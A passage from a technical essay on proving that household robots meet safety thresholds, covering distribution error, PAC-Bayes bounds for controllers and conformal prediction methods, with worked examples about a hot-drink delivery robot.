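A deterministic proof would avoid the problem, but He and colleagues reject it as a general method for robots that work in many places, mainly because it takes too much computation. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of details that describe them. Twenty yes-or-no details, such as whether the rug is loose, give about a million combinations, and forty give about a trillion. The time to verify a neural network can also grow exponentially with its size, and current tools handle only some network designs.

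Engineers can save computation with cautious approximations. For example, they can assume that a dog may reach any point within four metres in the next second, without working out how dogs move. This makes the proof manageable, but the robot may then have to stop whenever a dog is in the room. He et al. warn that such caution can make a system unusable.

They therefore keep deterministic proof for the scenarios where it works. The engineers choose a set of scenarios, Ω, that they can verify formally, and the proof then needs two parts:

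for every s in Ω, f(s) = 0, and

the risk from scenarios outside Ω is below θ.

In the hot-drink example, Ω might contain deliveries of a lidded cup across a level floor with nobody within four metres. The remaining scenarios would include open mugs, toddlers and bolting dogs. For these, the maker tests a sample and bounds the failure rate statistically.

The second part counts failures outside Ω as a share of all deliveries. If 2 percent of deliveries fall outside Ω and the robot fails in 2 percent of those, the residual risk is 0.4 in 1,000. A tester who samples only outside Ω must therefore multiply the measured failure rate by the weight of the remainder. In their supplement, He and colleagues include this factor, but they assume that P-hat gives the remainder about the same weight as P does. If 6 percent of real deliveries fall outside Ω, the risk is 1.2 in 1,000. The robot then exceeds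 a threshold of 1 in 1,000, although the test results are the same.

Real thresholds can be far stricter. Besides the survey figure of 5 in 10 million for cars, He and colleagues cite a limit for aircraft of one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a million household robots working an hour a day would together have one failure about every 2.7 years.

### The bound, line by line

Let R be the residual risk:

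R = E_P[f].

The maker does not have P, so the first step is to add and subtract the average over P-hat:

R = E_P-hat[f] + (E_P[f] − E_P-hat[f]).

The bracket is the distribution error. The maker cannot calculate E_P-hat[f] exactly either, because that would mean running every scenario. So the tester draws n scenarios, s₁ to sₙ, from P-hat and averages over those:

E_P-hat[f] = (1/n) Σ f(sᵢ) + (E_P-hat[f] − (1/n) Σ f(sᵢ)).

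This bracket is the sampling error. Finally, the tests take place in a simulator or a mock kitchen, where the tester records a result f-hat that may differ from what would happen in a home:

(1/n) Σ f(sᵢ) = (1/n) Σ f-hat(sᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (f(sᵢ) − f-hat(sᵢ)).

The last sum is the gap between test and real behaviour. Putting the three lines together gives

R = measured failure rate + behaviour gap + sampling error + distribution error.

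So far this is exact. The errors can be negative and may partly cancel, but the maker does not know their signs. He and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each, which turns the equation into an upper bound:

R ≤ measured failure rate + |behaviour gap| + |sampling error| + |distribution error|.

If the right-hand side is below θ, then R is too.

### The three errors in a kitchen

Suppose the maker tests the hot-drink robot in a mock kitchen against a failure-rate threshold of 1 in 1,000 and sees no spills in 10,000 runs. The measured failure rate is 0, so whether the proof succeeds depends on the three errors.

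The behaviour gap arises because the mock kitchen has a mannequin and a motorised toy dog. A real dog may jump up at the cup, so some runs that pass in the laboratory would fail in a home with the same layout. The maker can measure this gap by repeating some of the scenarios under real conditions.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run a small number of scenarios both in simulation and on the real robot, then use the average difference to correct the estimate from a much larger set of simulations. For example, if the robot fails in 2 percent of 10,000 simulated runs, but the real robot fails 3 percentage points more often than the simulated one in the paired runs, the corrected estimate is 5 percent. In their experiments with robot arms, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision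 by 20 to 25 percent, but it did not help when the simulator was too inaccurate. It also requires the tester to draw the scenarios independently from the true distribution, so it corrects the behaviour gap but not an error in P-hat.

The sampling error comes from luck. If dogs bolt during 1 in 1,000 deliveries under P-hat, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing no bolting dog. He and colleagues estimate this error with the central limit theorem, by which the average of n runs has a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a spread of σ/√n, where σ is the spread of single results. They acknowledge that this gives no guaranteed upper bound. The estimate is also least useful when the robot does well, because after a test without failures the estimate of σ is zero, and so is the estimated error. The zero-failure rule avoids this problem. For 10,000 runs without a failure, it gives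 an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.3 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence.

The distribution error would remain even if the maker ran infinitely many tests in a perfect copy of each scenario. With the invented rates from before, the robot spills in 1 of 10,000 deliveries without a dog and in 1 of 200 with one. If P-hat has dogs present at 10 percent of deliveries and the true share is 15 percent, the distribution error is

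0.05 × (0.005 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.25 in 1,000.

Suppose the paired runs show that the behaviour gap is at most 0.2 in 1,000. This gap and the sampling error of 0.3 together take up half of the threshold, so the distribution error has to stay below 0.5 in 1,000. An error of 0.25 would meet this limit. But a maker who knew that the true share of dogs was 15 percent would have put it into P-hat, so the maker needs an upper bound on an error that nobody can observe directly.

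### The largest gap times the failure region

He and colleagues offer a simple bound:

|distribution error| ≤ largest gap between the densities p and p-hat × volume of the failure region.

The bound holds because f is 0 outside the failure region, and inside it p and p-hat differ by no more than their largest gap there. The bound can be useful when there are few scenarios. If a robot faces only ten kinds of delivery, always fails in one and never in the others, and P-hat is wrong by at most 0.0002 for each kind, the distribution error is at most 0.2 in 1,000.

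Forty yes-or-no details give about 1.1 trillion scenarios. If the robot fails in one in a thousand of them, the failure region contains 1.1 billion scenarios. To bring the bound below 1 in 1,000, the largest gap must be smaller than about 1 in 1.1 trillion. An ordinary scenario, such as an uneventful delivery in an empty hallway, may have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and P-hat would have to match that probability to within about one part in 100 million. A larger error would push the bound above 1 in 1,000, even though the robot never fails in that scenario.

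In an unbounded space, the bound can be infinite. Suppose the robot drops everything heavier than five kilograms, and the scenario description sets no upper limit on weight. The failure region then stretches from five kilograms to infinity, and multiplying any gap by this infinite volume makes the bound infinite. The true distribution error may still be tiny, because people rarely ask a robot to carry very heavy objects.

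He and colleagues suggest searching for the scenario with the largest gap between p and p-hat, but in practice a search can only compare the two where p is known. They concede that the worst scenarios are likely to be rare ones with hardly any data, and call for research on tighter bounds.

### Total variation distance

A bound that always stays finite uses the total variation distance between P and P-hat, TV(P, P-hat), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. For any failure function with values between 0 and 1,

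|E_P[f] − E_P-hat[f]| ≤ TV(P, P-hat).

To see why, let A be the set of scenarios that are more likely under P than under P-hat. The distribution error is the sum of f(s) · (p(s) − p-hat(s)) over all scenarios. This sum is largest when f is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals P(A) − P-hat(A), the total variation distance. Swapping the two distributions gives the same bound for negative errors. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022), a paper on learning theory, uses this distance because it bounds how much the average of any such function can differ between two distributions. No smaller bound is possible without knowing anything about where the robot fails.

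The total variation distance is at most 1, however many details a scenario has, but the proof succeeds only if the distance is smaller than what remains of θ after subtracting the other terms. In the mock-kitchen example, 0.0005 remains. If P-hat is wrong only about the share of deliveries with a dog, putting it at 10 percent when it is really 15, the distance is 0.05. This is a hundred times too large, even though the actual error of 0.00025 would have been acceptable.

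Reducing the distance to 0.0005 takes a lot of data. Estimating the share of dogs alone to within 0.05 percentage points takes about two million independently sampled deliveries. For a distribution over k kinds of scenario, *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) gives a required sample size that grows as k/ε², where ε is the sum of the absolute errors, or twice the total variation distance. With 1,000 kinds, that is on the order of a billion deliveries. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) points out that if the number of kinds is unlimited, no sample size is enough for every possible distribution.

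If the tester can draw runs from P itself, 6,000 runs without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate is below 0.0005. This takes far fewer samples than learning all of P, because the tester only needs to estimate one average.

The maker can get a tighter bound with some knowledge of f. If the robot's failure rate is at most M in every kind of home, the distribution error is at most M · TV(P, P-hat). In the dog example, M is 1 in 200, so the bound is 0.005 × 0.05, or 0.25 in 1,000, which is almost exactly the true error. But M is hard to establish because it has to hold for every kind of home, including kinds missing from P-hat.

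### Why the verified region does not help here

He et al. show in their supplement that proving most scenarios safe does not reduce the distribution error. Inside Ω, f is 0, so each scenario there adds 0 · (p(s) − p-hat(s)) = 0 to the error, whether or not anyone has verified it. All of the error comes from scenarios where the robot can fail, which are outside Ω.

The split also means that the maker no longer needs an accurate model of how deliveries are distributed within Ω. Tests can concentrate on the remaining scenarios, which reduces the sampling error for a given number of runs, and false alarms in verified scenarios no longer count. The bounds on the distribution error can also become tighter, because the maker only has to compare P and P-hat outside Ω. But if P-hat underestimates how often dogs appear, verifying more deliveries without dogs does not reduce the resulting error.

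### A type of home that nobody sampled

The most harmful error in P-hat may be a type of home that it leaves out altogether. Suppose that in 1 percent of homes someone breathes through an oxygen tube that trails across the floor, and that no such home is in the maker's data. The robot catches its wheels on the tube and spills the drink on somebody in 5 percent of its deliveries there. If R₀ is the failure rate in all other homes, and every home makes equally many deliveries, the true residual risk is

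R = 0.99 · R₀ + 0.01 · 0.05.

The second part is 5 in 10,000. Even if the maker improves the robot until R₀ is zero and it passes a million tests drawn from P-hat, R will still be at least 5 in 10,000. In the mock-kitchen example, this one omission uses up almost all the margin left for distribution error. If the threshold is 5 in 10 million, the second part alone is a thousand times too large, and the maker could safely ignore homes with a tube only if they made up less than 1 in 100,000 of all homes.

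In a household with an oxygen tube and four deliveries a day, the robot would spill a drink on somebody about every five days.

An obvious remedy is to visit more homes before building P-hat. If a type has weight w, a random sample of n homes misses it with probability (1 − w)^n. For a type that makes up 3 percent of homes and a sample of 100,

0.97^100 ≈ 0.048,

so the sample misses the type about one time in twenty. It misses a type with a weight of 1 percent more than one time in three. To have a 95 percent chance of including a type with a weight of 1 in 100,000, the maker would need to visit about 300,000 homes.

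If exactly one home in a sample of 100 has an oxygen tube, the true share of such homes could still plausibly be anything from 0.03 to 5.4 percent. The maker would also need many deliveries in such homes to learn that the robot fails in 5 percent of those deliveries.

A maker can estimate how much a sample has missed, without knowing what is missing, by counting the types that appear in it exactly once. This method goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If 12 of 100 sampled homes are each the only one of their type in the sample, about 12 percent of all homes probably belong to types that the sample does not contain. The estimate depends on how finely the maker sorts homes into types, and it doesn't measure how the robot would perform in the missing types. But a maker who finds 12 single-example types in a sample of 100 homes should not claim that P-hat is within 0.0005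 of P.

### Rare movements in familiar situations

P-hat can also be badly wrong about situations that appear in the data thousands of times. Many robots predict a region that should contain a nearby person's path with a stated probability, then plan around that region. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, examined how accurate those probabilities are.

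The published methods that Cheng and colleagues surveyed allowed the prediction to fail with a probability of 0.001 or more. Even at 0.001, failures can add up quickly because the robot makes predictions so often. If that probability applies to each ten-second period, an hour has 360 periods and 0.36 expected violations, or about one violation every three hours. A household robot that spends only 15 minutes a day near people would have one about every 11 days. Not every violation is a collision, but the safety guarantee no longer applies when one occurs. Cheng and colleagues argue that safety-critical robots need a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million.

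They tested the usual models on highD, a dataset of vehicle movements filmed by drones above German highways. For each test vehicle, they looked for recorded vehicles in similar traffic whose paths had stayed within two feet of its own for the first two seconds. They then fitted a model to what those vehicles did next and counted how often the test vehicles left the predicted region. They made prediction easier than it would be for any real robot by telling the models which lane each driver was heading for and checking the predictions over only two seconds.

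A Gaussian model, which assumes that deviations follow a bell curve, was reasonable down to a violation probability of about 0.01. Below that, it often misjudged the frequency of violations by orders of magnitude. Combining up to four bell curves did not help. A region meant to fail about once in 10 million times was also impractical, because it extended into the neighbouring lanes and would have left other cars no room to drive alongside. In a hallway, a robot with such a region around every person might never get past anyone.

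Models that assume no particular shape for the distribution had too little data. One of them, quantile regression, draws a region around the required share of recorded paths, but at very low probabilities hardly any recorded paths lie outside the region to show where its edge should be. The smallest probability that this model predicted accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. Cheng and colleagues extended this trend to a probability of 1 in 100 million and estimated that they would need trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. For comparison, they put all driving in the United States in 2018 at about 5 trillion kilometres.

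These results concern highways, where movement is more regular than in a kitchen. Cheng and colleagues suggest replacing some of the statistics with rules that other drivers must obey, for example that a driver may not pretend to yield and then speed up. This is sensible for traffic but of little use around a two-year-old, who can't be expected to follow such rules.

### What later work has solved

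Later researchers have largely dealt with the problem of assuming a distribution of the wrong shape. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, predict a person's movements from camera images and then apply conformal prediction. They run the trained predictor on recordings not used in training, measure how far each body joint is from its predicted position, and enlarge the predicted regions until they would have contained 99.99 percent of the true positions. The method does not assume a bell curve, but it does require new movements to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source.

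Thumm and colleagues also found a way around the need for extremely rare prediction errors. A prediction error is dangerous only if the robot then touches the person, so they estimate

dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × probability of a prediction error × probability of dangerous contact, given an error.

The robot makes 900,000 checks an hour, and in at most 1.3 percent of them some joint leaves its predicted region. To estimate the last factor, the researchers replayed the recorded errors at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot arm, and 4 of these led to dangerous contact. Their upper limit for the whole product is 9.5 in 10 million per hour, with 99.999 percent confidence. With the bell-curve formula instead of conformal prediction, the limit was 1.6 in 100 per hour, about 17,000 times higher.

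Cheng and colleagues' target of 1 in 100 million per ten seconds equals 3.6 in a million per hour. Thumm and colleagues therefore reached a rate below this target, which had seemed to need trillions of kilometres of data, although their rate counts only dangerous contacts, not all prediction errors.

But the figure holds only under their test distribution, as they say. All the test movements came from one person. The simulation placed that person at random within ten metres of the robot, which put them in its path for 2.3 minutes per hour. Two people cooking beside a robot in a narrow kitchen would be in its path far more often. The random placement also treats the robot's position as unrelated to how the person moves. In a home, someone may lunge toward the robot because the cup is tipping, so the unusual movement happens while the robot's arm is nearby.

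In other recent work, the distribution error appears in the guarantee. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) adjust a robot's safety margin according to how uncertain its predictions are. Their bound on the expected error is α + β, where the user chooses α, and β is a total variation term for how much the data change over time. They acknowledge that β is "difficult to compute" in practice and expect it to be small if the changes are gradual. That may be reasonable from one second to the next in a crowd, but it is much less reasonable when a robot moves from a flat with one adult to a house with toddlers.

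In simulated crowds, their robot collided with someone in 3 percent of runs, compared with 38.8 percent for a standard controller that ignored the uncertainty. They aimed for a probability of about 99 percent of staying safe at each tenth-of-a-second step, so the guarantee alone would allow a violation every ten seconds on average. The robot did much better than that, but the theorem does not guarantee the low collision rate, which was measured in these simulated crowds.

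The simulated people in those crowds behaved like pedestrians in recordings made without a robot. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that each new robot plan changes how the people nearby move, which invalidates regions calibrated beforehand. It proposes simulating people's reactions to each plan and recalculating the regions before the robot acts. The guarantee then depends on how closely the simulated people resemble the real ones, so the maker again has to justify a P-hat, this time for how a family reacts to its robot.

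## Guarantees from a sample of environments

A maker who does not know P can still prove something about it by testing the robot in real environments chosen at random. The zero-failure rule covers the simplest case, in which the software is final before the test begins. But most makers want to use their sample to improve the robot too, and a robot tuned on 1,000 kitchens will usually do better in those kitchens than in new ones. PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory, gives an upper limit on that difference. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the limit holds with a high, stated probability.

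### Environments as data points

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied this theory to robots by treating each environment as one data point, as an image classifier treats each picture. An environment here is anything outside the robot that affects the result, such as a field of obstacles, a gust of wind or an object to pick up. They assume that environments come from some fixed distribution and that the maker has N independent draws from it. The method does not require anyone to write the distribution down, because they consider that unrealistic for real places. The robot's cost in each environment lies between 0 and 1, like the failure function f.

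The theory also needs a probability distribution over controllers. Before looking at any data, the maker lists the possible controllers and gives each a weight. These starting weights, W₀, are the prior. Training on the sample then produces new weights, W, and the deployed robot picks a controller at random according to W. A poor prior loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

In the first demonstration, a simulated wheeled robot measured the distance to obstacles in 20 directions and turned away from the near ones. Two numbers determined how strongly it reacted to each direction. Majumdar and colleagues chose 50 combinations of these numbers, which gave 50 controllers, each with a starting weight of 1/50.

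### The bound and how to train against it

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample,

E_P[cost] ≤ average cost in the sample + √( (KL(W‖W₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

The left side is the residual risk, averaged over scenarios and over the robot's random choice of controller. The maker measures the first term on the right. The square root is the penalty for having only N environments and for using them to choose the controller.

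KL(W‖W₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of W(i) · ln(W(i)/W₀(i)) over all controllers i. It measures how far training has moved the weights. It is 0 if they have not moved, and ln 50, or about 3.9, if training has put all the weight on one of 50 controllers that started with equal weights. The other symbol, δ, is the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the bound is false, and Majumdar and colleagues set it to 0.01.

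With 1,000 environments, the penalty is 0.066 if the weights do not change and 0.080 if all the weight moves to one controller. With 100 environments, the penalty is 0.24 if all the weight moves to one controller.

Majumdar and colleagues minimise the whole right side of the bound, whereas an ordinary training method would minimise only the average cost in the sample. A controller that does slightly better in the sample therefore gains weight only if the improvement exceeds the extra penalty. For a finite list of controllers, convex optimisation finds the best weights. For a neural network, they give each trainable parameter a normal distribution and adjust the distributions step by step. A cost that is either 0 or 1 has no slope to follow, so they train on a smooth substitute, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and then calculate the final bound with the real cost.

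The final bound uses a tighter form, the largest failure rate q for which the divergence between the sample's failure rate and q is at most (KL(W‖W₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/N. When the sample contains no failures, this bound shrinks as 1/N, apart from the slowly growing logarithm, while the square-root form shrinks only as 1/√N. The difference matters a great deal at the failure rates that safety requires.

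### The results beside a safety threshold

The table gives the main results from 2020, all with 99 percent confidence. The last column shows how many failures each guarantee would still allow.

| Task | Sample | Guaranteed success | Measured success | Failures permitted per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot avoiding obstacles, simulated | 1,000 obstacle fields | 87.9% | about 91% | 121 |
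| Arm grasping objects, simulated | 2,000 objects | 70.6% | 82.0% | 294 |
| Small drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000 simulated fields | 88.6% | 18 of 20 real flights | 114 |

These results were strong for their time because the guarantees covered learned controllers using depth cameras in new environments. The training penalty also improved the controller, raising its success rate on new objects from about 78 percent to 82 percent.

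All three guarantees, though, allow failure rates more than 100 times higher than a threshold of 1 in 1,000. Most of the wheeled robot's shortfall comes from its controllers, which crashed in about 8 percent of obstacle fields, so even with 10,000 fields the guarantee rose only to 90.4 percent. The drone failed in two of 20 flights, which is consistent with the bound but also with a failure rate of up to 28 percent.

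A much better robot could reach the threshold with this method. If training selects one of 50 controllers and that controller never fails in the sample, the tighter PAC-Bayes bound falls below 1 in 1,000 after about 14,000 environments. The zero-failure rule requires about 4,600 at the same confidence, but none of them can have been used in training. Getting the PAC-Bayes bound below 5 failures in 10 million would take about 36 million environments.

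### Where the premises come from

The simulated experiments satisfied the premises by construction. A program placed 20 to 40 cylinders at random in each field, so a distribution existed and the draws were independent. The drone results also depend on simulated sensor readings. The drone flew in a real netted area, but a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured, using obstacle positions from a motion-tracking system. The test therefore left out the errors of a real sensor.

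Homes do not come from a program, so the maker first has to name a population and then sample from it at random.

The method also requires measuring how well every candidate controller performs in every sampled environment. A simulated run takes only about a hundredth of a second, but testing in real kitchens would mean letting bad controllers do dangerous things, such as carrying hot tea past a family. Majumdar and colleagues suggest training on hardware only for tasks that are not safety-critical, such as grasping. If the maker simulates the sampled kitchens instead, there is again a gap between test and real behaviour. If the maker uses a program to generate kitchens, the method again relies on an estimated distribution.

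Independence is the assumption that robot data most obviously violate. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, explain that each movement constrains what a robot can see and do next, so its observations come in long, correlated sequences. They argue that simply collecting more data cannot fix this, and propose planning the robot's movements so that, over time, it covers an area in specified proportions. This can make data from one flat more informative about that flat, but someone still has to specify the proportions. The paper lists where this target distribution comes from among the field's main open challenges.

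A toy problem in the same review shows another limit. A learner has to find a hidden rectangle by testing whether points inside a fixed square also lie in the rectangle. A finer grid of points locates the edges more precisely, but if part of the rectangle lies outside the square, testing more points inside will not reveal that part. Similarly, a robot maker who samples only city flats will not learn about farmhouses by sampling more flats.

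### Sixty thousand deliveries, twenty homes

Suppose a maker picks 20 homes at random, runs 3,000 deliveries in each and sees no spills. Only the homes are drawn independently, so the sample size N in the PAC-Bayes bound is 20. Each data point is the failure rate within one home, which the 3,000 deliveries measure quite precisely. At 99 percent confidence, the bound on the average failure rate over all homes is 29 percent. If N were 60,000, the total number of deliveries, the bound would be as low as 0.018 percent.

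More deliveries in the same homes would provide no evidence about a home elsewhere whose floor makes the robot slip every time. The 77,000 trials in four office buildings had the same limitation. The 60,000 deliveries would be much stronger evidence if the maker could show that homes differ little, but 20 homes are too few to show that.

Some robotics papers now state explicitly what they count as one independent sample. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (2026) states its guarantee per trial, with new obstacle, start and goal positions each time, because measurements within a trial are correlated. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) treats each run as independent after an operator has reset and randomised the scene. That is reasonable for estimating a success rate on scenes the operator can arrange, but runs in one laboratory are not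 a sample of different homes.

Other recent work addresses how many trials are needed to compare controllers. According to the survey *Physical AI*, telling a success rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent takes about 356 independent trials of each controller, and an audit of one popular benchmark found that many reported improvements were not statistically significant. The survey also warns against stopping a fixed-size test early because the results look good. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers a sequential test that allows early stopping without raising the risk of a false conclusion, and it accepts partial scores as well as plain success or failure. Such methods reduce the number of trials, which is very useful when each takes several minutes. However, they compare controllers under the distribution that the tester samples and do not establish whether that distribution resembles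 any real home.

### The average and the single home

Even a perfect sample of homes yields a guarantee only for the average failure rate across homes, which can hide a home where the robot is very dangerous. If the robot spills every drink in one of 5,000 equally busy homes and none in the others, its average failure rate is 1 in 5,000.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in medicine. A doctor gives each patient a range for the likely effect of a drug, and the ranges are correct for 95 percent of patients. The ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients. Statisticians call the average guarantee marginal and the guarantee for each case conditional.

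A strict limit on the average failure rate also gives some protection to groups, by the same arithmetic that limits the number of bad homes in a fleet. If a group accounts for a share w of all deliveries, an average of at most w · θ keeps the group's failure rate at or below θ. To protect every group that makes up at least 1 percent of deliveries at a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the maker has to prove an average below 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 trials without a failure at 95 percent confidence. Protecting each of 5,000 homes would take about 15 million.

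Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no cleverer method exists for prediction ranges without assumptions about the distribution or limits on the groups. If the guarantee must hold for each individual case, and cases vary continuously so that no two are exactly alike, the ranges become infinitely wide on average. A robot predicting a person's position under such a guarantee would have to allow for the person being anywhere. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) starts from the same impossibility result and looks for a weaker but achievable goal.

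Choosing the groups in advance is more practical. A maker could name ten kinds of home, such as flats with a toddler, and test each separately. For 95 percent confidence in all ten results together, each kind needs about 5,300 clean deliveries from independently chosen homes, or 53,000 in total. A family then has a figure for homes like its own, but not for its own home. To get that figure, the robot could make 2,995 clean deliveries there, which would take about two years at four a day. By then the toddler would be at or near school age, and conditions in the home would have changed since the first deliveries.

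### Conformal prediction

PAC-Bayes bounds a controller's average loss. Conformal prediction, the method behind the enlarged regions around a person's joints, also needs only a sample. It replaces a single prediction with a set of possible answers and controls how often that set leaves out the right one, which is useful when the robot has to detect that its prediction is uncertain.

The maker begins with N calibration cases, past cases whose right answer is known and which played no part in training the predictor. Each case gets a score that is high if the predictor considered the right answer unlikely. For a tolerated error rate ε, the maker sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

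k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

This score is the cut-off, or quantile. In a new case, the robot keeps every answer whose score does not exceed it.

The proof requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The score of the right answer in the new case is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to N + 1, so the probability that it is among the k lowest is k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. For example, with 99 calibration cases and ε = 0.15, k is 85, and the set contains the right answer with probability 0.85.

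This argument holds for any shape of P and any quality of predictor, although a bad predictor produces large sets. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but calibration cases from an office and new cases from a family kitchen generally are not.

### A robot that asks which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. If somebody says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, a wrong guess could start a fire. In KnowNo, the paper's system, a language model proposes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each. The conformal score is 1 minus the confidence in the right option. If only one option passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks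 a person for help.

The basic guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as new cases, but a maker has only one calibration set. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter cut-off, so that the target would hold for 99 percent of possible calibration sets. Being this sure of 85 percent success requires calibrating for about 89 percent.

In an office kitchen test, a mobile robot had to choose a correct plan in at least 85 percent of trials. It did so in 87 percent and asked for help in 67 percent. A simpler method was right equally often but asked for help in 81 percent, and a robot that never asked was right in 62 percent. The guarantee also held with a different language model. In a test of plans alone, GPT-3.5 had a bias towards certain answer letters, and the system compensated by asking for help in 86 percent of trials.

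The office robot completed only 76 percent of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The theorem does not cover such failures, because it assumes that the robot can perform the chosen step. It also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly and that the person answers truthfully.

Tasks with several steps need another adjustment, since each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and score each one by the robot's lowest confidence in a correct step. In a sorting task with a target of 75 percent, the robot planned 76 percent of the sequences correctly and completed 74 percent. It needed help at least once in 92 percent of the sequences.

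The language models of 2023 were weak by current standards, and a robot with a better one would ask for help less often under the same guarantee. A better model would not reduce the number of calibration cases much, because that number depends on the allowed error rate ε. For ε = 1 in 1,000, the maker needs at least 999 cases. To be 99 percent confident that the guarantee holds for one particular calibration set, the maker needs about 4,600, the same number that the zero-failure rule gives.

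Researchers have since extended the approach. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) uses conformal prediction in fine-tuning the language model, *CommCP* (2026) applies it to messages between cooperating robots, and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses it when translating spoken-style instructions into formal logic. Ren and colleagues suggested that a robot might collect its calibration examples from its user at home. The household would then have its own guarantee, but this would require several hundred labelled requests and the assumption that later requests resemble them.

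### Every distribution within a chosen distance

If new cases come from a different distribution, the maker can ask for a guarantee that holds for every distribution within some distance of the sampled one. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) does this for conformal prediction by raising the cut-off score enough to cover the worst distribution in the set. There is good reason to expect shifts, since error rates rose by 50 to 100 percent when other researchers rebuilt two famous image test sets by following the original procedures.

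Majumdar and colleagues extended their own bound in the same way. They trained on fields with mostly small obstacles and allowed for any distribution within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.0819 from the training distribution, which was enough to include fields with larger obstacles. Using 5,000 environments, they could guarantee 80.3 percent success across this whole set of distributions, compared with 93 percent for a controller trained and used on the original distribution.

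The hot drink example gives a sense of how large a divergence of 0.0819 is. The invented rates from before were 1 spill in 10,000 deliveries without a dog and 1 in 200 with one. If the share of deliveries with a dog rises from 10 to 24 percent and nothing else changes, the divergence is almost exactly 0.082, and the true failure rate rises from 0.59 to about 1.3 in 1,000. But a guarantee for every distribution within that distance has to allow for about 28 failures in 1,000, because some of those distributions specifically make the failing deliveries more common.

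The method is very demanding when the allowed failure rate is low. To keep the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 under every distribution within a distance of 0.0819 of the original, the rate under the original would have to be below about 1 in 10³⁹, which no test could establish. A smaller distance would help, but the set might then exclude the distribution of homes where the robot will work.

Some homes lie outside the set no matter what finite distance bounds it, because the divergence is infinite if the new distribution gives a positive probability to something that had probability zero in the sampled one. For example, a home with a dog is always outside the set if the sampled population contains no dogs.

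Someone therefore has to choose the distance, because the data from the original homes are not enough to determine it. Cauchois and colleagues call the choice a longstanding problem and describe their own procedure for estimating plausible shifts as heuristic. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, say that nobody can know the distance without prior knowledge, and mention that it could be treated as a "tuning knob". A maker has an interest in choosing a small distance, so a regulator may want to set it or at least ask for the reasons behind it.

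Rahaman and colleagues reduce the distance between the calibration data and the new setting by measuring something that explains the shift, such as traffic density. A generative model then produces calibration data for the measured value, and a few recordings from the new setting show how far off the model is. Without such recordings, they use data from the most similar settings. In a simulated two-lane corridor with ten shifted test settings, the robust versions met their target of 90 percent in all ten, while plans based on one fixed calibration set often led to collisions.

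A home robot could do something similar by counting the people in the kitchen. This would work if the count explained most of the change in how they move, but would not help much if the change came mainly from something else, such as one of them being drunk.

### People who react to a new controller

The shift may also come from the robot itself, because people react to each new controller. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle this in rounds. In each round the robot runs its current controller many times and measures how far people stray from their predicted paths. Before it switches, it widens its safety margin by

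β · (size of the change in the controller),

where β limits how strongly people's movements can respond to a given change in the robot's. Small updates need little extra margin, so the robot can start cautiously and become more efficient without losing the guarantee between rounds.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the method's predicted region contained the pedestrian's path at the target rate of 90 percent in every round. Recalibrating without the extra margin reduced that rate to almost zero in the early rounds.

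The guarantee depends on a valid β and on a first controller that is already safe. For adults walking down a corridor, a moderate β may be realistic. A sleeping dog is more difficult, because it may ignore a robot that passes at one speed and leap up when the robot goes slightly faster. A β large enough to cover that reaction would leave the robot with a useless margin. The car and pedestrian example also used 1,000 runs per round, which is easy in simulation but would take most of a year for a robot that serves four drinks a day.

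### Correcting the error rate along the way

Adaptive conformal inference needs no assumption about how the distribution changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the predictor adjust itself after every result. Suppose the robot predicts a region for a person's hand and wants it to be wrong at a long-run rate α. At step t it draws the region using a working error rate α_t, where a smaller α_t gives a larger region. It then records err_t, which is 1 if the hand left the region and 0 if it did not, and updates

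α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is a small step size. After an error the next region is larger, and after a correct prediction it is slightly smaller.

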